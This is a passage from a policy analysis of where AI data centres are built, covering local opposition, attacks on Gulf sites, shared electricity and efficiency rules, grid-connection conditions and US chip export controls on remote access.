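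Opponents of data centres object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and some fear that AI will take their jobs. Developers have usually responded by choosing a friendlier state. That is getting harder, since legislators have proposed bans even in lightly regulated states such as Georgia and Oklahoma. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, treats local opposition as one of several constraints that could push a meaningful share of construction abroad.

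The Carnegie ranking makes this plausible, because the United States would lose its place near the top with a year's delay. But a county's ban delays only the projects in that county, and another county will often accept them. The federal government may also provide sites. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* reports on projects that would use federal land, where local authorities have less say. So the effect abroad probably depends on whether opposition blocks projects in most of the states that welcome data centres, which it has not yet done.

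Companies that leave may also meet the same opposition elsewhere. Digital Journal's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026) reports that several hundred activists occupied the Amsterdam site in November, during two days of protest across Europe. A local moratorium does little for people who want to slow AI down, rather than protect one town, if the data centre is built elsewhere. They would need the other possible hosts to agree to limits too.

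### The case for a coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think democracies should share the construction of AI data centres. They argue that the United States cannot host them all because its power supply is tight, public opposition is growing, and many foreign customers will need compute nearby or under their own privacy laws. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will draw more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. By another estimate, the American grid added only about 50 GW of steady capacity between 2000 and 2023.

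The Gulf states could not fill the gap alone. Running 100 GW all year would take 876 TWh, and the six Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 TWh in 2023. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone. Allies also have money to invest. Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

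The proposed coalition is a loose network with no treaty or headquarters. Countries would form small groups for particular problems, such as minerals or safety research, and coordinate taxes through larger bodies such as the G7. This makes it easy to start, but in the subsidy game a limit on subsidies lasts only if members can detect cheating and respond to it. A loose network has no obvious way to do either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step, but it isn't quite the proposed coalition because it includes Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies.

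One objection is that a coalition would speed up the race to build powerful AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that they want to change relative progress, not speed up construction overall, and that a clear lead would let democracies take more care over safety. This is only partly convincing, because most of their proposals would speed up construction in absolute terms, and China might respond by building more. A lead also would not stop American companies from racing one another. The extra speed may be limited for now because chips are scarce, so a new site in Finland would partly take chips from sites elsewhere. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that the company's biggest problem is power. If so, faster grid connections would put more chips to work.

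Poorer countries could also lose out. A coalition built on capital, chips and spare electricity has little reason to include states without them, and no African country has signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Supporters can point to a separate statement on access to AI, which 35 countries have signed, and to training programmes that could expand, but neither provides much compute. China's organisation gives these countries another option, which may eventually give the United States a stronger reason than fairness to offer them something.

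Allies' most serious worry is dependence on the United States. A future administration could impose tariffs, withhold chips or cut off services during a dispute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call such worries understandable but consider American technology and capital indispensable. This explains why allies need the United States, but doesn't give them a reason to trust it. They argue more convincingly that a host country has some power of its own. It can tax and inspect a data centre on its soil, and even a single-digit percentage of world compute would give it leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. A looser coalition also leaves allies free to make other deals, as France has done with the UAE on a data centre venture worth more than $30 billion.

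### Data centres as military targets

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. They hit two in the UAE directly, and a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain, and cut its power, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. Fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Another strike damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain in April, and falling shrapnel slightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai.

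The effects spread quickly because so many companies used the same sites. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran’s Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* describes banking apps that stopped working across the UAE, failures at payment companies and the collapse of a ride-hailing service. Cheap drones had disabled buildings worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Iran's state media claimed that the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that the Gulf states took on this risk when they sided with Washington on AI and the American military used the infrastructure. If so, an agreement to keep military work out of civilian data centres might reduce the risk, provided that enemies believed it was being followed.

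The attacks did not end the Gulf's plans. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, writes that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate but failed. Keeping data centres at home would not remove the risk either. Experts told Axios (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026) that American sites could also be vulnerable to strikes and cyberattacks, and that security agencies have little spare capacity to replace losses.

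Brookings does not conclude that the United States should avoid building abroad. Its August paper opens a nine-month project and mainly defines the problem, which is to decide which kinds of work can go in which countries and under what conditions. It identifies four risks:

- Spies or insiders could steal a model's weights or sabotage the site.
- The host's laws could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates.
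- The United States could become dependent on the host, which could use this in a dispute.
- An enemy could destroy the building.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite leverage as a reason for allies to host data centres. From the American point of view, that leverage is thus a danger. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the dependence as mutual but unequal, at least in the Gulf, where the hosts help the United States to expand quickly but need its technology. Contracts and treaties can address some of these risks, but Brookings notes that they cannot guarantee a building's physical safety, and that even costly defences may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

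Spreading capacity across regions limits how much a single attack can destroy. If each region has a 5% chance of losing its data centres in a given year, putting all capacity in one region carries a 5% chance of losing everything. Splitting it equally among four regions raises the chance of losing at least one share to about 19%, but cuts the chance of losing all four to about one in 160,000. The average loss is the same. These figures assume that the regions' risks are independent, but a world war or a cyberattack on shared software would hit several regions at once.

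Spreading data centres across countries suits running models better than training them. A company can run copies of a finished model in several countries and send users to another site if one fails, though each copy is another target for theft. Training usually has to stay on one site, so the choice of country matters more than the number of countries.

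## Common rules on electricity supply

Host countries also compete through their electricity rules. A government that requires data centres to buy clean power, or to pay for the lines that serve them, may lose projects to a neighbour that requires neither. Shared rules would reduce that risk, just as a shared limit on subsidies would. The table lists five kinds of rule that governments could agree on.

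| Rule | What the operator would have to do | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report how much electricity each site uses and where it comes from | The energy regulator, by comparing reports with the grid company's meters |
| Efficiency standard | Keep the electricity that goes to cooling and other overheads below a set level | An auditor with access to meters inside the building |
| Clean power requirement | Buy or build enough low-carbon generation | A registry that issues a certificate for each unit of clean electricity and cancels it after use |
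| Cost allocation | Pay for the lines and power stations that the site makes necessary | The regulator that approves electricity prices |
| Flexible demand | Use less electricity when the grid is short | The grid operator, from its own meters |

All of these checks would be national, so other governments would have to trust them or agree on an outside body to audit a sample of sites.

### Disclosure and efficiency

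Grid planners have to forecast demand from companies that disclose little about it. The IEA now projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, slightly above its earlier figure of 950 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) found that most international frameworks on the subject are voluntary. Under one of these, a G7 reporting scheme, 18 of the first 20 companies to respond mentioned energy or the environment, but each could largely choose its own measures.

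The EU is the main exception. Its Energy Efficiency Directive has required public reporting from data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts since 2023, according to the European Commission. Operators must also send data to a European database, including their use of electricity, water and renewable energy. At about one kilowatt per H100 chip, a site with only 500 of them would reach the threshold.

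These reports are less useful for compute governance than the low threshold suggests, because they cover electricity, not chips. The usual international measures do not separate AI from other computing, as Tanner and colleagues point out, so a bank's servers and an AI cluster can look alike. IEEE, an engineering association, is working on a standard that would separate the two. Confidentiality is another difficulty. The law firm DLA Piper describes repeated problems with commercially sensitive figures, and the Commission's public dashboard shows the data in aggregate.

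Efficiency rules usually rely on power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = electricity used by the whole site / electricity used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity went to the computers. The EU plans a mandatory rating scheme that would give each data centre an energy grade. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), sets grades from A, for a PUE of 1.15 or less, to G, for a PUE above 1.9. The Commission published a revised draft on 2 July, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. A spokesperson said that month that adoption would follow within weeks.

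*Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), by the data centre research firm Uptime Intelligence, criticises the March draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment. Suppose a site uses 100 MW for its chips and 20 MW for cooling and other overheads, which gives it a PUE of 1.2 and a B grade. The owner then installs chips that do the same work with 50 MW, and overheads fall to 13 MW. Total consumption drops from 120 MW to 63 MW, but the PUE rises to 1.26 and the grade falls to C.

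A standard for useful work per kilowatt-hour would avoid this problem but be harder to write, because chips do different kinds of work and a fair test for one may not suit another. The Commission has started a study as a step towards minimum performance standards. *Parallel Visions, Shared Pressures* (Miller, Giraud-Reeves and colleagues, 2025) recommends high efficiency standards at the international level.

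### Clean power and hourly matching

Data centre operators signed about half of all corporate clean power contracts in 2025, according to *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails*, an analysis by the American environmental group NRDC. Many of these contracts are power purchase agreements, in which a company promises to buy electricity from a particular plant for many years. Companies typically compare a year's clean power purchases with that year's total electricity use, so a company can claim 100% clean power even if its data centres run on gas every night.

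Hourly matching is stricter. It counts clean electricity only if a plant generates it in the same hour in which the data centre uses it:

hourly match = Σ min(Lₜ, Cₜ) / Σ Lₜ

Here Lₜ is the data centre's load in hour t, and Cₜ is the clean electricity that its owner has bought for that hour. The formula takes the smaller of the two, so a surplus at noon cannot make up for a shortage at midnight.

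Suppose the owner of a data centre with a constant load of 100 MW buys the output of a 300 MW solar farm that runs at full power for eight hours a day. The farm generates 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day, which equals the data centre's daily use, so the match over the whole day is 100%. But the data centre can use only 100 MW of the solar power during those eight hours, or 800 MWh, so the hourly match is 800 / 2,400, or 33%.

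If the solar capacity were increased to 600 MW, the owner would buy twice as much clean electricity as the site uses, but the hourly match would still be 33%. A battery that stored 400 MWh of the surplus would supply the site for four more hours and raise the match to 50%, ignoring losses. Reaching 100% with solar power alone would take 1,600 MWh of storage. Wind, hydroelectric or nuclear power could instead supply some of the electricity needed at night.

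Even a perfect hourly match does not guarantee lower emissions. Amazon bought a data centre campus in Pennsylvania that draws its power directly from the neighbouring Susquehanna nuclear station. The supply is clean at every hour, but the station already existed, so other power stations, some of which may burn gas, have to replace the power that the campus takes from other users. Microsoft's agreement to restart part of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is different because it brings back capacity that was out of use.

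The plant's location also matters, since a solar farm in Spain can supply little electricity to a data centre in Ireland. NRDC warns that clean power purchases can increase fossil fuel generation if they add nothing to existing supply or if the grid cannot deliver the electricity where and when the data centre needs it. A sound common rule would therefore count only electricity that new or reopened plants generate on the data centre's own grid, in the same hour that the data centre uses it.

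Governments would also have to agree on which energy sources count as clean. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants data centres to run on renewable energy, which normally excludes nuclear power. The EU's rating scheme may be broader, since a July draft would allow nuclear and geothermal energy into the calculations, according to Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres*. This matters to France, which gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power and advertises this to AI companies.

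### How strict rules can move emissions abroad

Suppose that country A requires new data centres to meet a high hourly match and country B has no such rule. A company that planned to use 1 TWh a year in A, enough for a steady load of about 114 MW, decides to build in B instead. A's grid emits 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and B's emits 500 grams. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, so the annual emissions are:

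- in A: 1 billion kWh × 50 g = 50,000 tonnes
- in B: 1 billion kWh × 500 g = 500,000 tonnes

A's strict rule has improved its own figures and raised the world's emissions by 450,000 tonnes a year. The estimate is simplified because it uses each grid's average emissions, while the real effect depends on which power stations run more to serve the new load. If A had no clean power to spare and would have burned gas for the data centre, the move would do less harm.

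The company could still report low emissions in B. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most companies use, it would publish two emissions figures, one based on the local grid and one based on the electricity it has bought. The grid-based figure would be 500,000 tonnes, but the purchase-based figure could be close to zero if the company had bought enough clean electricity elsewhere. A revision of the protocol, still under discussion in 2026, would keep both figures and tighten the rules for the purchase-based one.

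Shared disclosure rules would reveal the difference in emissions but not prevent it. An efficiency standard would help only a little. Lowering the site's PUE from 1.5 to 1.2 would cut consumption for the same computing from 1 TWh to 0.8 TWh. The site would then emit 400,000 tonnes in B, eight times what it would emit in A at a PUE of 1.5.

A shared clean power requirement would do much more. If both countries required data centres to match 90% of their electricity use, hour by hour, with clean power from new plants on the same grid, the data centre in B would draw only a tenth of its electricity from the country's ordinary mix. Generating that tenth would emit 50,000 tonnes, as much as running the whole data centre on A's ordinary mix. The company could still choose B for other reasons, but it would gain little by moving there to avoid the rule.

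As with subsidies, this works only if the agreement covers the countries where companies would otherwise go. A smaller group could also apply its standard to the computing it buys from abroad. The European Commission (2026) hopes its rating scheme will guide procurement of digital services, but the scheme covers only data centres in Europe, so foreign sites would need an equivalent rating.

### Paying for lines and power stations

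To connect a large data centre, the grid company may have to build a substation or a high-voltage line, and it usually recovers the cost through charges on electricity over many years. This becomes a problem when the data centre uses less electricity than its owner requested. According to the IEA, operators often request an oversized connection at first and add servers gradually.

Suppose a grid company spends $300 million on equipment for a new site and sets its charges to recover the money if the site uses all the power it requested. If the site uses only a third, its owner pays $100 million and other customers cover the remaining $200 million. A rule that the owner must pay for at least 80% of the requested capacity would bring in $240 million and leave other customers with $60 million. It would also discourage inflated requests. NRDC suggests similar protections, including firm load commitments,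 enforceable schedules for load growth, and financial guarantees.

Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity. Ireland has a capacity market, which pays power stations to be available and recovers the cost through electricity bills. Between 2018 and 2024, 67% of its contracts went to gas plants, at a cost of €5 billion. Data centres did not cause all of that spending, but the country has to sign more such contracts as they need more capacity.

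An international limit on subsidies would also have to cover grid charges, because a free power line is a hidden subsidy. Governments could agree that a data centre pays the costs it causes and let each regulator publish how it calculated them. Prices could still differ between countries.

### Cutting demand when the grid is strained

Grids have to be large enough for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity most of the rest of the time. A data centre that can use less power during those peak hours may be able to connect without new power stations. Engineers call this a non-firm or flexible connection, because the grid company doesn't guarantee full power at all times.

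An operator can cut a data centre's demand on the grid by pausing work that isn't urgent, sending requests to another region, or switching to on-site batteries or generators. In a trial at an Oracle data centre, software cut the site's power draw by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs and redirecting some requests, without harming the quality of service. Tanner and colleagues, who describe the trial, also cite a Duke University estimate that the American grid could take roughly 100 GW of additional data centres without new power stations if they limited their use during the few hours of highest demand each year. The IEA has reportedly put the potential at about 110 GW for the United States and the EU together.

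The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the more than 2,500 GW of projects waiting worldwide. This estimate differs from the Duke figure mainly because it covers solar farms, batteries and other projects as well as data centres.

Cuts in data centres' electricity use can be large but brief. The German think tank Agora Energiewende modelled a European rule that would require data centres to be flexible for 1.5% of the hours in a year, or about 131 hours, affecting 0.6% of their electricity use. For a constant load, this means an average cut of 40% during those hours. The rule would make 4 GW of fossil and other thermal power stations unnecessary by 2035 and save €500 million a year.

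A flexible connection that lets a data centre start a year earlier looks worthwhile for its owner. A 100 MW site in the Carnegie model earns about $2.4 billion a year at its starting rents. Losing 0.6% of that would cost about $14 million a year, or at most $173 million over twelve years, while starting a year earlier is worth $543 million. The connection would probably be worth accepting even if the cuts were twice as large as in Agora's scenario.

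It is uncertain how many data centres can do this. The energy think tank Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* finds that only 3% of global data centre capacity could shift its power demand, and that on-site generation and storage have more potential. This doesn't directly contradict the Duke estimate, which assumes that data centres are flexible and calculates how much room the grid would then have. But it suggests that much of the flexibility will have to come from on-site generators and batteries. Running diesel or gas generators whenever the grid is short of power helps the grid but pollutes the air nearby, and batteries are cleaner. Data centres have around 5 GW of longer-duration batteries today and could have 20–25 GW by 2030, according to IEA figures reported in the energy news service New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*.

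Neighbouring countries have a particular reason to coordinate because they can run short of power at the same time. A data centre operator in France may plan to send computing work to Germany when French power is scarce, while an operator in Germany plans the opposite. If a cold spell hits both countries, neither plan works. Grid operators could avoid this by sharing their forecasts and checking that data centres aren't relying on the same spare capacity.

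### Which existing schemes are binding

Apart from the EU's rules, recent international initiatives on data centre electricity create few duties. At London Climate Action Week in June 2026, Guterres proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. The National reported that he called on every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems and to power all its data centres with renewable energy by 2030. He has no power to enforce this appeal.

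Mayors launched the Global Urban Data Centres Pact in the same week. Euronews' *40 mayors worldwide unite to fight back* (2026) reports 40 signatories, while The National reports 36 cities. The pact calls for data centres that use resources efficiently, involve local residents and keep costs down. Its effect will depend on each city's planning powers. A mayor who can refuse a building permit can insist on these aims, but national or state governments make many of the decisions about grids and power stations.

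Britain's scheme offers more to companies that comply. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on 28 October, sets tests that the government encourages all data centres to meet. Strategic data centres must meet them to qualify for additional government action. New sites should have a PUE of 1.3 or better, which would be a C in the EU's March draft. Operators of strategic sites should report their energy and water use, emissions and flexibility each year, and data centres should cover any energy costs they create. Companies that don't want the additional help can ignore the covenant, but they must still follow ordinary planning and environmental law.

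The covenant is national, but its method would also suit an international agreement. The British government wants 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030, so it has a reason to help companies build, and it can ask for better conduct in return. Several governments could offer faster approval on the same terms. However, a government in a hurry to add capacity may accept vague promises.

The COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, did not produce a binding deal on data centres either. It closed on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its main political statement, the Antalya Pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for an organisation that champions developing countries, so their account is not neutral, but the failure itself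 is not in dispute. According to Hindustan Times' *COP31 pushes industrial electrification, responsible AI as climate priorities* (2026), the conference's initiatives did include an Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, though such a pledge is much weaker than a treaty obligation.

### Conditions on a grid connection

A government can enforce many of these rules through the grid connection. A developer applies for a certain amount of power, and the grid company studies whether its lines can carry the load. They then sign an agreement on the capacity, the date and the price. If the developer hasn't met the terms, the grid company can refuse to switch the site on.

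Conditions on grid connections are a strong lever because the wait for power is long, averaging seven to ten years in Europe's traditional data centre hubs according to the IEA. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study by the energy research company BloombergNEF, reviews the conditions that major markets already set. Some markets require developers to show that a project is well advanced or to put down money, some make them compete for scarce capacity, and others ask them to bring their own generation or accept a flexible connection.

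These conditions concern money, timing and electricity, but a government could add conditions on AI safety. It could require the owner of a large site to report how many AI chips are inside, verify the identity of major customers, protect model weights against theft and admit inspectors. An AI regulator would certify that the site met the safety conditions, so the grid company would only need to check that the certificate was valid.

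If the rule applied to connections of 50 MW or more, enough for about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a developer might avoid it by asking for two 45 MW connections on neighbouring plots. The regulator would therefore have to add up the capacity of all sites under common control. The government would probably also need a new law, because grid companies often have a duty to treat similar customers alike and could not refuse a customer on their own initiative.

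Control over electricity supply gives regulators the most influence before a data centre opens. Afterwards, cutting the power to punish a violation would also hurt hospitals, banks or other customers that use the site. Regulators could keep some influence by releasing the capacity in stages. For example, a site could receive 50 MW at first and another 50 MW a year later, after inspectors had confirmed its reports. This would be little burden to an honest operator that was installing its servers gradually anyway.

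Metering a site's electricity use may help inspectors find an undeclared data centre, but it doesn't show whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering ordinary requests. Conditions on the electricity connection can give inspectors a right of access, but inspectors still need a way to check the computing itself.

### Data centres that bypass the grid

On-site power weakens rules on grid connections because a developer with its own gas turbines can start running a data centre without one. BloombergNEF has identified 114 GW of gas capacity, planned or running, that would serve data centres on site, nearly 90% of it in the United States.

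Much of this may never be built. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only 15–27 GW by 2030, and it found through satellite tracking that about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. It also doubts that on-site power will be faster for data centres at scale, because turbines are scarce. Still, even 15 GW would power about 15 million H100-equivalents by the rule of thumb used earlier, nearly as many as Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

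On-site gas also worsens climate change. BloombergNEF finds that these plants emit more per unit of electricity than the grid in the markets where developers are building them. If all the announced American plants were built, they would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Many are meant to be temporary, but once an owner has paid for a gas plant, it may be cheaper to keep running it after the grid connection arrives.

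Strict conditions on grid connections could push more developers towards gas. On-site power already saves an American site 12 months in the Carnegie model. Safety checks that added three months to the grid connection would increase the saving to 15 months. A government could avoid this by running the checks while the developer waits for power, or by giving sites that pass them an earlier place in the queue.

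It is more reliable to attach the conditions to the data centre itself. A licence for every site above a certain size would apply whether its electricity came from the grid or from turbines on site. Governments that don't want a new licence could use the permits that on-site power plants already need for construction, air pollution and gas pipelines. But these permits often come from different authorities, and a local air quality office is not well placed to judge an AI company's security. Most operators also plan to join the grid eventually, which gives the government another chance to set conditions, but by then the chips may have been running for years.

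## Chip export licences as rules on who may use data centres abroad

A developer with its own gas turbines can avoid conditions on a grid connection, but in many countries it can buy advanced AI chips only if the US government permits the sale. The United States can therefore use export licences to influence who uses the chips in a data centre in Malaysia, even though it has no authority over the site's land or power lines.

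### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues chip export licences. A hypothetical Singaporean cloud company might order 5,000 Nvidia H100s for a data centre in Malaysia.

The seller starts with the chip itself. BIS controls AI chips mainly by speed, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

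TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The strictest category of control starts at a TPP of 4,800.

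The rules also depend on the destination. Every shipment of such chips to some countries needs a licence, and Malaysia has been one of those countries since November 2026.

The seller also has to find out who the end user is and where its ultimate parent company is based. Companies from Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, need a licence even if the chips go to another country. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence for almost any American product.

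The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse an export licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips, security measures or regular reports. A January 2026 rule allows BIS to approve some sales to China case by case if they meet certain conditions. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. In 2024, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a form of advance approval for data centres in specified countries.

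The controls still apply after delivery. If the Singaporean company sends the chips to Thailand, that is a "reexport" and may need another licence. A sale to another company within Malaysia may also need one.

American law can apply to a Taiwanese-made chip sold by a Singaporean company because it covers many foreign products made with American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the latest rule keeps this principle's worldwide scope for advanced chips. The United States can block the supply of new chips to a data centre in Malaysia, though it can't normally switch off those already there. In the Carnegie model the owner replaces its chips every four years, so an operator that breaks the rules risks being left with outdated equipment. This threat works only if no other country can supply similar chips in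 large numbers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its country tiers

The Biden administration tried to turn this influence into a worldwide system with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models.

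The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. Arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India, Poland, Singapore and the UAE, each had a cap on chip purchases for 2025 to 2027, which they could double by agreeing security standards with the United States. Trusted companies could get separate approval to exceed the cap.

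The rule also covered remote access. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers had to certify that they would not pass on chips outside the favoured countries, even by renting out access. For orders above 253 million TPP, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export. The table converts the rule's main limits, and the limit BIS adopted in November 2026, into numbers of H100s at about a kilowatt each.

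| Limit | TPP | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for Chinese and other restricted customers without a licence (2026) | 12 million | 760 | 0.8 MW |
| Order that required a certificate in advance (2025) | 253 million | 16,000 | 16 MW |
| Basic cap for a middle-tier country (2025) | 790 million | 50,000 | 50 MW |

The national cap now looks small. A single large AI site commonly has ten times that power.

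Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's changes, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade law summary. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and several US allies had objected to it. The European Commission complained that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. Morrison Foerster writes that the announcement left companies unsure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied, an uncertainty that lasted until BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

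### The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Instead of using tiers, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project for OpenAI and its partners. The UAE promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those on its own soil. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from unauthorised users. Press reports at the time said the UAE might receive 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and most of the rest to American companies operating there.

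Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. The Commerce Department then authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. At the Carnegie model's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would need about 90 MW, less than 2% of the capacity of the planned Abu Dhabi campus.

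These frameworks are political commitments and do not entitle either country to chips. Each shipment depends on a licence, so the United States can slow deliveries if it doubts the security measures or wants more investment. Individual licences are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the promised volume BIS has approved.

The November 2026 rule leaves the two Gulf states under a licence requirement. It restores the earlier requirement for a set of country groups that includes both states, and its exception for American companies applies only to five other countries. Microsoft would therefore need a licence to bring advanced chips to Abu Dhabi but might not need one to bring them to Malaysia.

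The political future of the deals is less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying on 20 November, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries". He threatened companies with penalties but gave no details, and had not yet briefed officials. If the statement became policy, it would contradict the Gulf deals, which the Iranian strikes in March had already made riskier for investors.

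### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 the administration considered applying similar terms to the whole world. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which summarises reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, describes a draft with requirements that rose with the size of the order:

- Orders of up to 1,000 chips would get a fairly simple review. Some could be exempt if the chipmaker monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from joining a large cluster.
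- Foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might need assurances from their government to the United States.
- Installations approaching 200,000 chips could also face visits by American inspectors.
- If one company would own more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have to make strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure.

Two hundred thousand GB300s would need roughly 500 MW, about the average size of the AI factories in the IEA's satellite count. The highest tier would therefore have applied to many ordinary projects for training leading models, and its terms resembled those the UAE had accepted. The draft combined security and investment aims, which call for different conditions. Inspections and software limits could reduce smuggling or dangerous use, but investment in Texas would not make a data centre in France more secure.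 Allies could reasonably have seen the investment requirement as a charge for access.

The administration withdrew the draft. Its replacement in November dropped the worldwide tiers and concentrated on China's access to compute.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to an official opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export because no goods, software or controlled technology crossed the border. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

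The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to restricted customers. These are companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. The rule therefore restricts the supply of chips rather than simply declaring cloud computing to be an export. BIS decides on applications case by case.

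The licence requirement has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. BIS considers these systems less dangerous, but the same chips can often train other models, so somebody still has to check how the customer uses the chips.

### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000. Either set of equipment would draw a little under one megawatt. The hypothetical Singaporean company could rent about 15% of its 5,000 H100s to restricted customers before it crossed the threshold, unless its licence for Malaysia set a lower limit.

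This is far too little to train a leading model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about a month to perform 10^26 FLOP, so 760 would need about 11 years. A company could still use them to fine-tune an existing model or answer many requests.

A data centre operator might try to avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings, so the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Twenty linked sites with 700 H100s each would count as 14,000 chips, whereas separate sites of that size would each be under the threshold.

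The rule is probably better at preventing training, which usually has to stay on one site, than inference. A customer could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators and send each inference request to whichever had room. Regulators would then have to decide whether the customer's own software counts as linking the sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add up the compute.

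TPP is also an imperfect measure of inference capacity. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but about 40% more memory bandwidth, so it can process more requests while counting the same towards the limit.

### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs the new licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the sale. Under American export rules, knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately ignores the facts. Chip sellers and data centres therefore have to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A Dubai company whose parent's parent is in Shanghai would count as Chinese.

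Suppose Nvidia sells chips to the Singaporean company after careful checks, when all the company's customers are Australian. A year later, the company signs a contract to provide 2,000 of the chips to a firm in Beijing. Nvidia hasn't broken the rule, because it didn't know about this plan when it sold the chips, but the Singaporean company needs a licence before it changes their use. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with an American seller. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply.

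Data centres that already provided this much compute to restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The most obvious sanction is therefore losing access to new chips, which matters much more to operators that plan to expand than to those content to keep their old equipment. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal.

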